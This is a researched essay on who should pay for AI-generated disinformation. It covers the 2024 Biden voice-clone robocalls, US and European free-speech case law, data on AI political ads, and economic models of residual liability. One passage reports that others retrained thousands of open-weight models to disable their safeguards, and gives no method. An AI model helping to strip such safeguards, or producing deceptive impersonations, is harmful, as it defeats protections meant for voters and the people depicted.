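# Liability for AI-made disinformation: dividing the cost between model developers, deployers and users

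## Who is involved, and the legal terms needed

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone makes or spreads with intent to deceive. Misinformation lacks that intent. Generative AI models, which learn from large collections of text, images or sound and produce new material of the same kind, have made several kinds of disinformation cheap to produce, including cloned voices, fabricated video and thousands of news articles. The person behind the falsehood often breaks existing law on fraud, defamation or elections. Whether the firm that built the model should bear part of the cost is much less settled. Legislators who want it to can make the firm pay when it was careless, make it pay regardless of care, protect it only if it takes certain precautions, or charge it a fee like those that already fund the collection of old batteries. Each option divides the cost differently among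 the people and companies involved, and one well-documented American case includes nearly all of them.

### The New Hampshire robocalls

On Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters answered calls in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to "save" their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered the calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, investigated, and its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how the calls were made. Kramer wrote a script, included the word "malarkey" because listeners associate it with Biden, and on Saturday morning sent it to an acquaintance who knew AI tools. A little over an hour later, the acquaintance sent back two recordings he had made with software from ElevenLabs, which develops voice models and sells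 access to them. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150.

The acquaintance was Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans. He said that the job had taken less than 20 minutes and cost him $1, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Orleans magician claims rival Democratic campaign asked him to make fake Biden robocalls*. (Kramer had done ballot work for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals, but told an interviewer that the Phillips campaign knew nothing of the calls.)

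Kramer then sent the recording, a list of likely Democratic voters and a caller ID number to Voice Broadcasting, a company that delivers recorded messages by phone. The number belonged to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was helping to run the write-in campaign for Biden and had no part in the scheme. Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls using the equipment of its sister company, Life Corporation. Lingo Telecom, a carrier, put 3,978 of them onto the telephone network.

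New Hampshire charged Kramer with felony voter suppression and with impersonating a candidate. He argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, and in June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all charges (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, Associated Press). The FCC fined him $6 million, setting $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls its staff had verified and doubling the total because the conduct was so serious. The offence was the false caller ID, so the statute would have applied equally to a human impersonator.

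The third case was a civil suit by the League of Women Voters, a group that promotes voting, and three people who had received the call. Kramer never appeared in court. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), the judge calculated $2,500 for each voter under a federal robocall law and two state election laws, then tripled it because Kramer had acted knowingly. The court entered judgment in November 2025 for $22,500 in all. It also barred Kramer from running such a campaign again anywhere in the country, as the League of Women Voters announced. Kramer said he would not pay, and he has also refused to pay the FCC's fine, according to an Associated Press report in Insurance Journal (2025).

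In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that FCC fines like Kramer's do not bind anyone until the Justice Department sues and wins before a jury. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the department has five years from the order to sue, and meanwhile no interest builds up and the agency cannot use the unpaid fine against the person who owes it. In Kramer's case the deadline to sue is the end of September 2029. By December 2026 no such suit had been reported.

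The telephone companies settled. Lingo had given its calls the highest caller ID rating, by which a carrier vouches that it can identify the customer and has confirmed the customer's link to the number. It had relied only on a certificate from Life, some earlier research on Life and 16 years of Life's traffic. The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty but accepted $1 million under its *Order* (2024) of that August, or about $250 for each call Lingo had vouched for. Lingo left the League's suit by agreement in March 2025. Life and Voice Broadcasting also settled in May, and the same court's *Consent Judgment* (2025) includes a plan for checking future campaigns but no payment. Lingo's $1 million, for careless checks on a customer's link to a phone number, is therefore the only payment on the public record that anyone involved agreed to make.

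The FCC's two penalties did not fall on Carpenter or ElevenLabs, and the League did not sue them. "I created the gun. I didn't shoot it," Carpenter told the Associated Press in a report carried by Fortune (2024), adding that he had thought Kramer worked for Biden. ElevenLabs traced the recording to its creator and suspended the account, according to an unnamed source in Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024). As far as these proceedings go, the company whose model made the voice faced no other consequence, and proposals for developer liability aim to fill that gap.

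### What each party could see and stop

Four roles recur in cases like this one. The developer trains a model and releases it, either through its own service or as a downloadable file. The deployer builds a model into a product and offers it to others. The user prompts the model and spreads the result. The platform, such as a social network, carries what other people post. ElevenLabs was both developer and deployer because it sold its own model through its own website. If an audiobook company had rented the model and put it in an app, that company would have been the deployer. Kramer and Carpenter shared the user's role, with Carpenter prompting the model and Kramer spreading the result. No social network took part, but the telephone companies played a similar role to a platform by carrying the message to its audience.

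Kramer knew the whole plan. Carpenter knew the script and whose voice he was copying, and could have refused. Voice Broadcasting had the recording, the list of targets and the caller ID. With Kramer's permission, it also added a closing line telling listeners to call the spoofed number if they wanted no more calls. An employee who listened to the recording critically might have stopped the campaign. The settlement now requires someone to listen to each recording and approve it before dialing starts.

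ElevenLabs's systems processed the voice and the script before anyone else in the chain had a finished recording, but they received no information about the call list, the caller ID or the broadcast date. A developer sees the content of a request much more clearly than its purpose. Biden's voice combined with a script discouraging people from voting was suspicious, but a satirist or someone training election officials might have typed the same words.

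ElevenLabs has since described several safeguards. It first announced a block on cloning the voices of presidential and prime ministerial candidates, beginning with the United States and Britain. By the November 2024 election, the block covered hundreds of politicians and celebrities, and anyone cloning a voice had to supply contact and payment details, according to the company's *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024). Its *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) also lists a check that compares an uploaded sample with the user's live reading of a fresh script, automated filters that can stop some content before the model produces it, and a system for tracing audio back to an account. Both documents are the company's own accounts and neither gives a failure rate, but they make it hard to argue that a developer in this position can do nothing.

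A developer can control how its model is used after release only if the model runs on the developer's own servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a hosting developer can do: monitor and limit usage, investigate abuse, update safeguards and cut users off. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, loses all these powers over each copy. Had Carpenter run a downloaded voice model on his laptop instead of using ElevenLabs, the model's developer would have had no account to suspend, no record of him and no way to recall the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month, and other people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Developers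 can try to plant a watermark or fingerprint in a model before release, but these signals are harder to sustain once the weights are out, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). A rule that rewards monitoring therefore offers little to the developer of a downloadable model, whose real choices all come before release.

Deliberate misuse of a model differs from a model's own mistake. In New Hampshire the model worked as its makers intended, reading out the text it was given in the voice it was given, and the lie was Kramer's. But if someone asks a chatbot an honest question about a neighbor and it produces a false criminal record, no user wanted the falsehood, so the neighbor can seek compensation only from the companies behind the chatbot. In a case of deliberate misuse there is always a more obvious culprit, and the developer's lawyers will blame that person.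 The question is then what the developer owes for someone else's wrong, and a ruling about a chatbot's mistake only partly settles it.

### The legal terms

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A shopkeeper who mops the floor without putting out a sign has to pay for a customer's broken wrist, but probably wouldn't if he had put out a sign and roped off the aisle. The customer has to show what a reasonable shopkeeper would have done and that the failure to do it caused the fall.

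Strict liability removes the first of those burdens, because the defendant pays whether or not it took reasonable care. If a bottle of lemonade bursts in a customer's hand, the bottler pays even if its inspections were as good as any in the trade. American courts still require the product to have a defect, which in the lemonade case is a flaw in one bottle. A design defect is a flaw that every unit shares because the maker planned it that way, and the injured person usually proves it by pointing to a safer design that would have been worth its cost. An example is a hedge trimmer whose blades keep running after the gardener lets go of the handle, when a spring switch would have added two dollars to the price. Weighing the two dollars against the injuries brings back much of the argument about reasonable care, and lawyers disagree about how strict this kind of liability is.

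Secondary liability is liability for knowingly helping or inducing someone else's wrong. If a man tells a locksmith that he plans to burgle a flat, and the locksmith cuts him a key, the locksmith shares the blame for the burglary. He does not share it if the man tells him a plausible story about a lost key, even though the key is just as useful to the burglar. Carpenter's remark about the gun was in effect a claim that he had believed such a story.

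A safe harbor protects a firm from liability, sometimes only if the firm meets stated conditions. Under American copyright law, a video site that promptly takes down a pirated film when the studio complains generally owes the studio no damages for hosting it. If the site ignores the complaint, it can lose this protection, but the studio must still sue and prove its case to win damages.

Extended producer responsibility (EPR), a concept from waste policy, makes producers pay for, or carry out, the handling of their products after sale. In the European Union, companies that sell batteries finance the collection boxes in supermarkets and the recycling that follows. This requires no lawsuit, and nobody has to show which company sold a given battery or that anyone was careless. That makes EPR attractive for disinformation, where the victim may never learn which model produced a fake.

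### Compensation, deterrence and the difference between a price and a ban

Liability has two aims. Compensation moves a loss from the person who suffered it to someone who ought to bear it, and deterrence gives people a reason not to cause the loss. In New Hampshire compensation failed almost completely. Of the thousands who received the call, three sued. All three had recognized the fake and voted anyway, so the $7,500 awarded to each was based on the statutes and did not measure any actual loss. Kramer has said he will not pay it. The League, which had spent money and staff time correcting the message, won an order against Kramer but no damages. Deterrence worked a little better, mainly on the companies, which accepted new checks. Kramer told investigators that he believed in what he had done.

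Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if he cannot pay damages, or if nobody can find or sue him. A foreign group working through throwaway accounts would be judgment-proof. Kramer does not quite fit the term, since his identity is known and the plaintiffs' lawyers have said they will explore further steps if he does not pay. One proposal for judgment-proof users is residual liability, under which the producer pays whatever part of the damages the user cannot.

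Any of these rules can put a cost on the developer and still leave the model on the market. A ban forbids an activity regardless of its value, while a price keeps it lawful and lets the firm decide how to respond. The size of the developer's share of the harm matters as much as the decision to impose one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a voice-cloning service earns $10 million a year from audiobooks and film dubbing, and that its users' fakes do $2 million of harm. A $300,000 filter would prevent half of that harm. If the developer must bear half of the harm, the filter saves it $500,000, so it buys the filter and stays in business. If its share is a tenth, the filter saves it only $100,000, so it does not buy the filter, even though doing so would prevent $1 million of harm.

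A liability charge can also act as a ban. A group that gives its model weights away has no paying customers to share even a modest bill, so a charge that ElevenLabs could absorb might stop the group from releasing anything.

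## Which disinformation harms a liability rule can reach

A court can make a developer pay a share of the cost of a harm only after somebody has sued over that harm and proved it. In American law, and roughly in most other legal systems, a person who wants damages has to establish that the defendant owed them a duty not to harm them in that way, that they suffered damage of a kind courts recognize, and that the defendant's conduct caused it. They must also be the right person to sue, which American lawyers call having standing.

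Disinformation meets these conditions to very different degrees. Some of it hurts an identified victim, such as a woman whose face appears in a fabricated video. Some hurts a defined group, such as voters in one county who receive the wrong election date. The rest does diffuse harm. People trust the news a little less, or spend a campaign arguing about something that never happened, and nobody can show a loss different from everyone else's.

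### Four test cases

The New Hampshire robocalls mainly hurt a defined group, because Kramer's list of likely Democratic voters fixed who the targets were.

In a hypothetical case with an identified victim, someone with a grudge against a head teacher uses a video model to make a clip of her hitting a pupil and posts it to a parents' group. The school dismisses her within the week.

One example of diffuse harm would be a foreign operation that posts thousands of model-written articles. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped a smaller operation, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their copy, and were trying to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Legitimate outlets published some of the copy.

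The last case, an unlabeled satirical video of a candidate, also has a real counterpart. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a video in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire." He labeled it as parody. Elon Musk shared it without that label, and Mary Franson, a Minnesota state legislator, reshared Musk's post, also without a label.

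### Harm to an identified victim

The head teacher has the easiest claim. Defamation law already obliges everyone not to publish damaging falsehoods about other people, so no court has to invent a duty. Her lost salary is damage that a jury can count. The school dismissed her because of the clip, which establishes causation unless the school had other reasons to let her go, and she can sue because she is the person in the video. Her only difficulties in suing the person who made the clip are finding him and collecting the money.

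If she sues the developer of the video model, her damage and her right to sue stay the same, but the rest of her claim becomes contested. Defamation fits badly because the developer published nothing to the parents' group and had never heard of her. She would need to rely on a different duty, to guard against what users do with the model. The developer would also argue that a stranger's deliberate wrong came between its model and her dismissal.

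Fraud works similarly. If a cloned voice persuades a bookkeeper to wire money to a thief, her employer has to show that she relied on the lie and that the firm lost money as a result. Bank records are strong evidence of both. Impersonation claims rest on laws against using someone's voice or likeness without consent, which vary by state. These claims are useful when the falsehood has barely harmed the victim's reputation. Biden and the former party chair whose number Kramer displayed were identified victims of the robocalls, though neither lost anything that a jury could easily value in dollars.

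### Harm to a defined group

A voter who stays home because a recording gave her the wrong date loses her chance to vote. That loss has no market price, and ordinary negligence law rarely compensates a loss without injury to a person or property. Legislators can provide a remedy through a statute that sets both the duty and the amount of damages. The three New Hampshire plaintiffs had no actual loss to claim and depended on such a statute. Fixed damages also make causation much easier to prove, because the voter has to show that she received the call but not how it affected her.

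When awards are fixed sums, the total bill can be trivial or ruinous, depending on how many recipients come forward. If each of the 9,581 robocalls had led to the same $7,500 award, the judgment would have been about $72 million instead of $22,500. A developer that had to share the bill would find it hard to plan for either outcome.

The claim fails where no statute covers the message. The federal robocall law applies to telephone calls, so it would not cover the same recording posted in a neighborhood chat. Unless a state election law applied, a voter fooled by the post would have to prove that she had meant to vote, believed the message and stayed home because of it, and then persuade a court to put a value on one vote.

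### Diffuse harm

Suppose a foreign operation publishes 5,000 articles and confidence in elections drops slightly. Every citizen has suffered the same small harm, and American courts generally deny standing to a plaintiff whose complaint everybody shares. The operation owed no particular reader a duty that a court would recognize. Nobody could separate the effect of its articles from that of real scandals, partisan television and the thousands of other stories people read that month. A state's attorney general might avoid the standing problem by suing on behalf of the public, but would still have to prove causation.

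Some people harmed by the operation do have ordinary legal claims, but these would compensate for only a small part of the harm. An editor who paid a fictitious freelancer can sue for fraud to recover the fee, and a politician falsely accused in an article of taking bribes can sue for defamation.

California's legislature tried to solve the standing problem by letting almost anyone sue, which is the obvious way to reach diffuse harm. Its 2024 law AB 2839 gave every recipient of "materially deceptive" election content a claim for damages, even against a person who had only reposted it. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a suit brought by Kohls and other satirists. He described the class of possible plaintiffs as "almost boundless" and called it the law's most significant departure from the established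 exceptions to First Amendment protection, because defamation and similar claims belong to people whom the falsehood harmed. He also saw a real risk that malicious suits would deter lawful speech.

### The limits set by free speech

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out a $500,000 libel award to a city commissioner in Alabama over a civil-rights advertisement that contained minor errors. It held that a public official suing for libel must prove "actual malice," meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The Court also refused to treat criticism of the police as an attack on the commissioner who supervised them, so a false story about election officials in general gives no particular official a claim.

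When someone fabricates a video of a senator, *Sullivan* hardly helps that person, who knows the scene never took place, but it greatly helps the developer, who usually knows nothing about the video. The head teacher is probably a private person, and private people can win by proving less. But the Court ruled in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that even in their cases, states may not hold publishers liable for defamation without some fault.

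A legislature that wanted to make developers strictly liable for defamatory output would run into the constitutional limit on strict liability for defamation. Supporters can argue that the wrong lies in a defective product and not in a publication, and courts would have to decide whether the limit still applies when the claim is framed as product liability. Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026), in *Deepfake Liability*, propose product liability for sexual deepfakes but warn that it may not reach political ones.

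*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) concerned a lie with no victim. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting to hold the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under a federal law against such claims. The Supreme Court struck the law down, holding that a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because the speaker knows it is false. Laws that validly punish lies typically require proof of a specific harm to somebody or a material benefit to the liar. The head teacher and the defrauded employer can supply that proof, but hardly anyone could supply it for a drop in public trust.

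Judge Mendez applied *Alvarez* to AB 2839. The law covered realistic fabricated audio or video of a candidate doing or saying something they had not, if it was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes about election officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in a result. He agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and gave the Biden robocalls as an example of the danger. But the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate and not fakes that flattered one, so it discriminated by viewpoint. It also required only a likelihood of harm, whereas fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and suffered a loss as a result.

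AB 2839 exempted satire only if it carried a label, in text so large that it would have filled the screen in many videos. The judge wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke." The Cyberlaw Clinic's *Clinic Represents EPIC in Election Deepfake Case* (2025) describes a brief that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, had filed in support of the state. EPIC compared AB 2839 with existing laws against impersonating officials and misusing a person's likeness, but conceded that AB 2839 went further.

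The ruling also describes laws that might survive. California could limit liability to false speech that actually interferes with voting, or to checkable facts such as the time, date, place or manner of voting. It could also allow only candidates harmed by the falsehood to sue. The first two options would cover a message giving voters the wrong date. They might not cover Kramer's script, which told people to save their vote for November, because that is closer to bad advice than to a false date. None of the options would cover the foreign articles, unless one contained a lie about how to vote or defamed a candidate.

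A companion law, AB 2655, would have made large platforms block deceptive election content. Judge Mendez struck it down on August 5, 2025 (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). He held that Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, overrode it (MediaPost, *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*). California appealed that September. The case page kept by Kohls's lawyers (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, 2024, *Kohls v. Bonta*) describes appeal arguments only about AB 2655 and lists no Ninth Circuit ruling.

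Minnesota instead has a criminal law that covers anyone who spreads a realistic fake of a person without that person's consent, near an election, intending to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Kohls and Franson asked the courts to suspend the law and lost, but on grounds that leave its constitutionality open. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026), the Eighth Circuit held that Franson, who had voted for the law, waited too long to ask, since more than sixteen months had gone by after the legislature passed it.

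In reaching that result, the court distinguished labeled parody from unlabeled reposts. Kohls's labeled parody fell outside the law because a reasonable viewer would not take it for real, while Franson's unlabeled repost was arguably covered. According to the record, a sitting governor and a sitting senator had found the video realistic. In a March 2026 petition for rehearing, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" appeared only in the video's title, not in the video itself, and that the statute makes no exception for such labels.

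X also sued and has not won either. A federal judge let its Section 230 claim go ahead but paused its constitutional claims, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December 2025 the judge ruled that X had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*.

The Harris video also shows how little a developer can learn from the output alone. Kohls's post and Franson's repost contained the same synthetic voice saying the same words. Only the label differed, and people added or dropped it after the model had generated the audio. A developer that had to pay for unlabeled satire could refuse to imitate politicians, or could build a mark into the audio. Refusing would block Kohls's original video as well as any reposts.

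The test is looser in Europe. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but allows restrictions that have a basis in law, serve a listed aim such as protecting other people's reputations, and are "necessary in a democratic society." The European Court of Human Rights considers whether a restriction is proportionate, without the strong presumption against content-based laws that defeated AB 2839. A narrow law on election fakes would therefore have better prospects in Europe than in the United States.

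The penalty must still be proportionate. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the court ruled for a lawyer whom Ukraine had convicted of handing out a forged newspaper that falsely reported a presidential candidate's death. He had not written the story and had passed on only a handful of copies, yet he received a suspended prison sentence and lost his license to practice. In *Tolstoy Miloslavsky v. United Kingdom* (1995), the court held that a libel award of £1.5 million, made under rules that gave judges too little control over juries, violated Article 10. A developer in Europe could therefore have grounds to challenge the size of a damages award even where the liability itself was sound.

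### How much circulates, and whom it persuades

The best recent counts come from American political advertising, which researchers already track. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May 2026 (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*). By September 4 it had found at least 164, on which sponsors had spent just under $80 million (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). In October the count reached 220 (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put total spending at $187 million. That is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies spending of at most about $62,000 in that cycle. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads.

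The Wesleyan researchers find AI ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, and they consider their totals an undercount because many states do not require a label. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that just under half of the ads in the May count carried a label, and that an October report found no label on more than 70% of AI campaign videos.

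These sums do not measure disinformation. They include ads with synthetic backgrounds as well as lifelike ads in which a group called Citizens for Sanity made James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for senator in Texas, appear to declare that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist." PolitiFact found six such ads mocking Talarico within several days. The sums also leave out covert material, like the Iranian articles. The public record of that material consists largely of what developers choose to disclose.

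People who doubt that AI fakes change much can cite the 2024 elections. Sixteen US states had passed laws on AI in elections and experts had warned of a flood of fakes, but PolitiFact concluded that December that it had not been "the AI election." The same month, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined known cases from elections around the world in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and argued that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Some of the most visible uses of AI were undisguised. NPR (2024) reported that in Indonesia the party Golkar had a synthetic Suharto, the country's long-dead dictator, endorse its candidates.

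*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) reports an experiment that presented Americans with invented political scandals in several formats. Many participants believed the fabricated videos, but no more than believed the same scandals as audio or written headlines. If that result holds generally, a video model makes lies cheaper to produce but no more convincing.

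The 2026 midterms have so far given the doubters more support. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reports Republican strategists saying that campaigns are still learning how to use the technology. Both are weak evidence, since Talarico might have won by more without the ads and the strategists were explaining heavy losses.

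There is also some evidence for larger effects, since conversation seems to persuade people more than advertising does. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, had people talk with a chatbot that argued for a candidate before the 2024 American election. A chatbot that favored Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale, several times the effect that earlier studies had found for television ads. In Canada and Poland, the shift was about ten points among opposition voters. The chatbots mostly argued from facts and evidence, some of it inaccurate, so the result concerns AI persuasion in general. A disinformation campaign would also have to get its targets to talk with a chatbot.

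Safeguards are also uneven. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that they consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognize AI-made images, audio or video, even their own. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, California's expert testified that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counter, while the satirists' expert pointed to crowd-sourced fact-checking that already works at scale. The judge accepted that deepfakes can influence voters but held that the state had not shown that milder remedies would fail.

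Much of the remaining worry concerns trust. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll in which 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms, though the poll did not measure exposure. Experts quoted in Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026) fear that voters will start to doubt genuine footage, and that a fake clip can still affect how voters feel about a candidate after they learn it was fake.

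Mike Masnick, a longtime critic of internet regulation who thinks the fear of deepfakes is overblown, wrote on Techdirt's *deepfakes* page in August 2026 that their main effect so far has been people caught on real video blaming AI, usually without success. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested that tactic on American voters. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation gained support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was video. Developer liability cannot reach this harm, because the politician lied about a real event and no model produced anything.

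Small average effects also weaken lawsuits over the fakes that models do produce. A candidate who lost by 40,000 votes and blamed a fabricated ad would have to show that the ad changed enough votes to change the result, and an experiment that measures an average shift cannot identify those voters. The head teacher does not have this problem, because her case depends on whether one employer believed one clip.

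## Who should pay when the user cannot: the economic argument

If the man who made the clip of the head teacher has no money or can't be found, she bears the loss of her salary unless the law makes someone else pay. Economists have studied this problem for decades, usually in cases involving cars, guns or factories. They look for the rule that minimizes the combined cost of harm and prevention. By that measure, a developer should pay only if making it liable lowers the total.

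### The cheapest way to prevent a harm

The economic argument usually starts with the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed making that party liable regardless of fault. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, explain that he wanted to minimize the total cost of injuries, precautions, spreading losses and running the liability system.

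The user who spreads a deliberate lie can prevent the harm most cheaply, by not spreading it. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, point out that a malicious user can refrain from uploading a deepfake sex video at no cost, while a platform has to pay for software or staff to find it. Similarly, Kramer could have prevented the New Hampshire calls for free, whereas the developer, ElevenLabs, would have needed a filter that recognized his script and let harmless ones through. If every liar paid for all the damage, there would be little economic reason to make the developer pay.

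### Users who cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little incentive to prevent it. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so he takes no more care than if the harm were $30,000. Suppose a $500 precaution would cut the chance of that harm by one percentage point. It would reduce society's expected loss by $1,000 but his own by only $300, so he skips it. He will also take up activities that he would avoid if he had to pay for all their consequences. In Shavell's model, people with few enough assets take no care at all under strict liability.

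A rich user who is hard to identify behaves much like one who cannot pay. If he has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, $100,000 of damages deters him about as much as $10,000 he was certain to pay.

Shavell considers several remedies, most of which fit disinformation badly. A state could require users to carry liability insurance, but that encourages care only if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and few insurers would knowingly cover a planned deception. It could require a minimum level of assets, but a student with no savings could not then use a voice model for a school play. Criminal penalties can deter people who have nothing to lose in a civil suit, though a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer and a foreign operative may never be tried. The state could also regulate safety directly. The remaining option is to extend liability to someone who has assets and some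 control over the wrongdoer's conduct.

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) named one form of this gatekeeper liability, which falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Standard examples are accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Lingo was a gatekeeper in New Hampshire, and a developer that runs its model on its own servers is one too. The developer of an open-weight model is closer to a lawnmower manufacturer, which chooses the design but can't see how the machine is used afterward.

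Developers might take precautions even without liability if their customers demanded them, and people do pay more for a product that is less likely to injure them. But the head teacher was not a customer of the video service, and the customer in her case had no wish to protect her. Spier and Van Loo call such people involuntary bystanders and consider the case for liability strongest when they are the ones hurt.

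### Hay and Spier's model

In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2004, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2005), Hay and Spier ask when a manufacturer should pay for harm its customers do to other people. Their leading example is guns, and their model covers both accidents and deliberate harm.

Manufacturers compete until the price of the product equals its cost. Each spends an amount x per unit on safety. The buyer spends y on care, which can include looking for an honest way to get what he wants if he is tempted to do wrong. The probability π(x, y) that a unit causes an injury falls as x or y rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An injury costs a third party d. The buyer has wealth w and is judgment-proof if w is smaller than d. The manufacturer can always pay.

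Each unit therefore costs society x + y + π(x, y)d, the sum of safety spending, care and expected harm. In the best outcome, x and y minimize this sum, and people buy the product only when it is worth more to them than the sum.

If buyers can pay for the harm they do, making them alone liable leads to the efficient outcome. A buyer who expects to pay for the expected harm, π(x, y)d, takes the right amount of care. He will also pay extra for a safer product because it lowers his expected liability, so manufacturers have a reason to supply one. He buys only if the product is worth its full cost to society. For example, if a film studio rents a voice model and could pay any likely judgment, making the developer liable too would not improve the outcome.

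This breaks down when buyers cannot pay for the full harm. The buyer then expects to pay only π(x, y)w in liability, so he takes too little care, will not pay for features that mostly protect strangers, and buys too much. Hay and Spier propose residual liability, which in their model makes the manufacturer pay d − w, the part of the harm the buyer cannot pay for. With Shavell's figures, the user would pay $30,000 and the manufacturer $70,000. The manufacturer adds its expected liability of π(x, y)(d − w) per unit to the price. Buyer and manufacturer together now face the whole harm, so the manufacturer chooses the right level of safety and the buyer pays the product's full cost to society. The buyer still takes too little care, because he can never lose more than w. But Hay and Spier prove that if buyers are all alike, no other way of dividing strict liability between the two does better.

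Residual liability also gives the victim some protection from the way juries apportion blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, found that they shifted fault from generative AI systems to the people using them, who usually have less money than the companies. If each defendant owes only its own share, that shift can leave the victim with less compensation. The shift matters less under residual liability, because the company covers whatever the user cannot pay. The rule does not help when jurors blame only the victim, as they did in 24% of the study's records.

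Hay and Spier's third result covers the case where some buyers do far more harm than others, none of them can pay for it, and the manufacturer cannot tell them apart. Under residual liability, the manufacturer has to charge everyone for the average harm. The efficient price would reflect the marginal harm, which is the harm done by buyers who would leave if the price rose slightly. The two are equal only by coincidence. If harmful buyers are more sensitive to price than others, residual liability sets the price too low but still does better than making only buyers liable. If they are less sensitive, it sets the price too high and can do worse than not holding the manufacturer liable at all.

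They illustrate the bad case with a product that costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine buyers in a hundred are harmless and value it at $12.99. The hundredth does $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. With no manufacturer liability, the price is $10, everyone buys, and society gains about $296 per hundred buyers. Under residual liability, the price rises to $13 to cover the average harm of $3. That is a cent more than the harmless buyers will pay, so they leave. The price then rises to $310, only the harmful buyer remains, and society gains just one cent.

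### A voice service with 100,000 subscribers

Disinformation may well resemble this bad case. Carpenter spent $1 and earned $150, so a price five times higher would hardly have deterred him. The same increase might deter a content farm that earns a fraction of a cent from each article.

In this invented example, a voice service has 100,000 subscribers, 1,000 of whom are harmful. Each harmful subscriber does $500 of expected harm that they cannot pay for. The total is $500,000, or $5 per subscriber, so a developer with residual liability raises its price by $5. The increase causes 10,000 harmless subscribers and 10 harmful ones to leave.

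Their departure prevents $5,000 of harm, about $0.50 for each person who left, so the $5 charge was roughly ten times too high. The harmless people who left had valued the service at up to $5 more than the old price. If they valued it at $2.50 more on average, they lost $25,000 in total, five times the harm prevented. The developer has not covered its costs either. Its remaining 89,990 subscribers include 990 harmful ones, so the average harm is now about $5.50 per subscriber and the price has to rise again.

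Now suppose the developer can install a safeguard, such as a filter on scripts, that costs $1 per subscriber and cuts harm by 60%. It saves $300,000 in damages for $100,000. A developer that owes the damages will install it, but one that owes nothing will not, because its harmful subscribers would never pay extra for it and its harmless ones don't need it. With the safeguard, the price has to rise by only $3, which covers $1 for the filter and $2 for the remaining harm.

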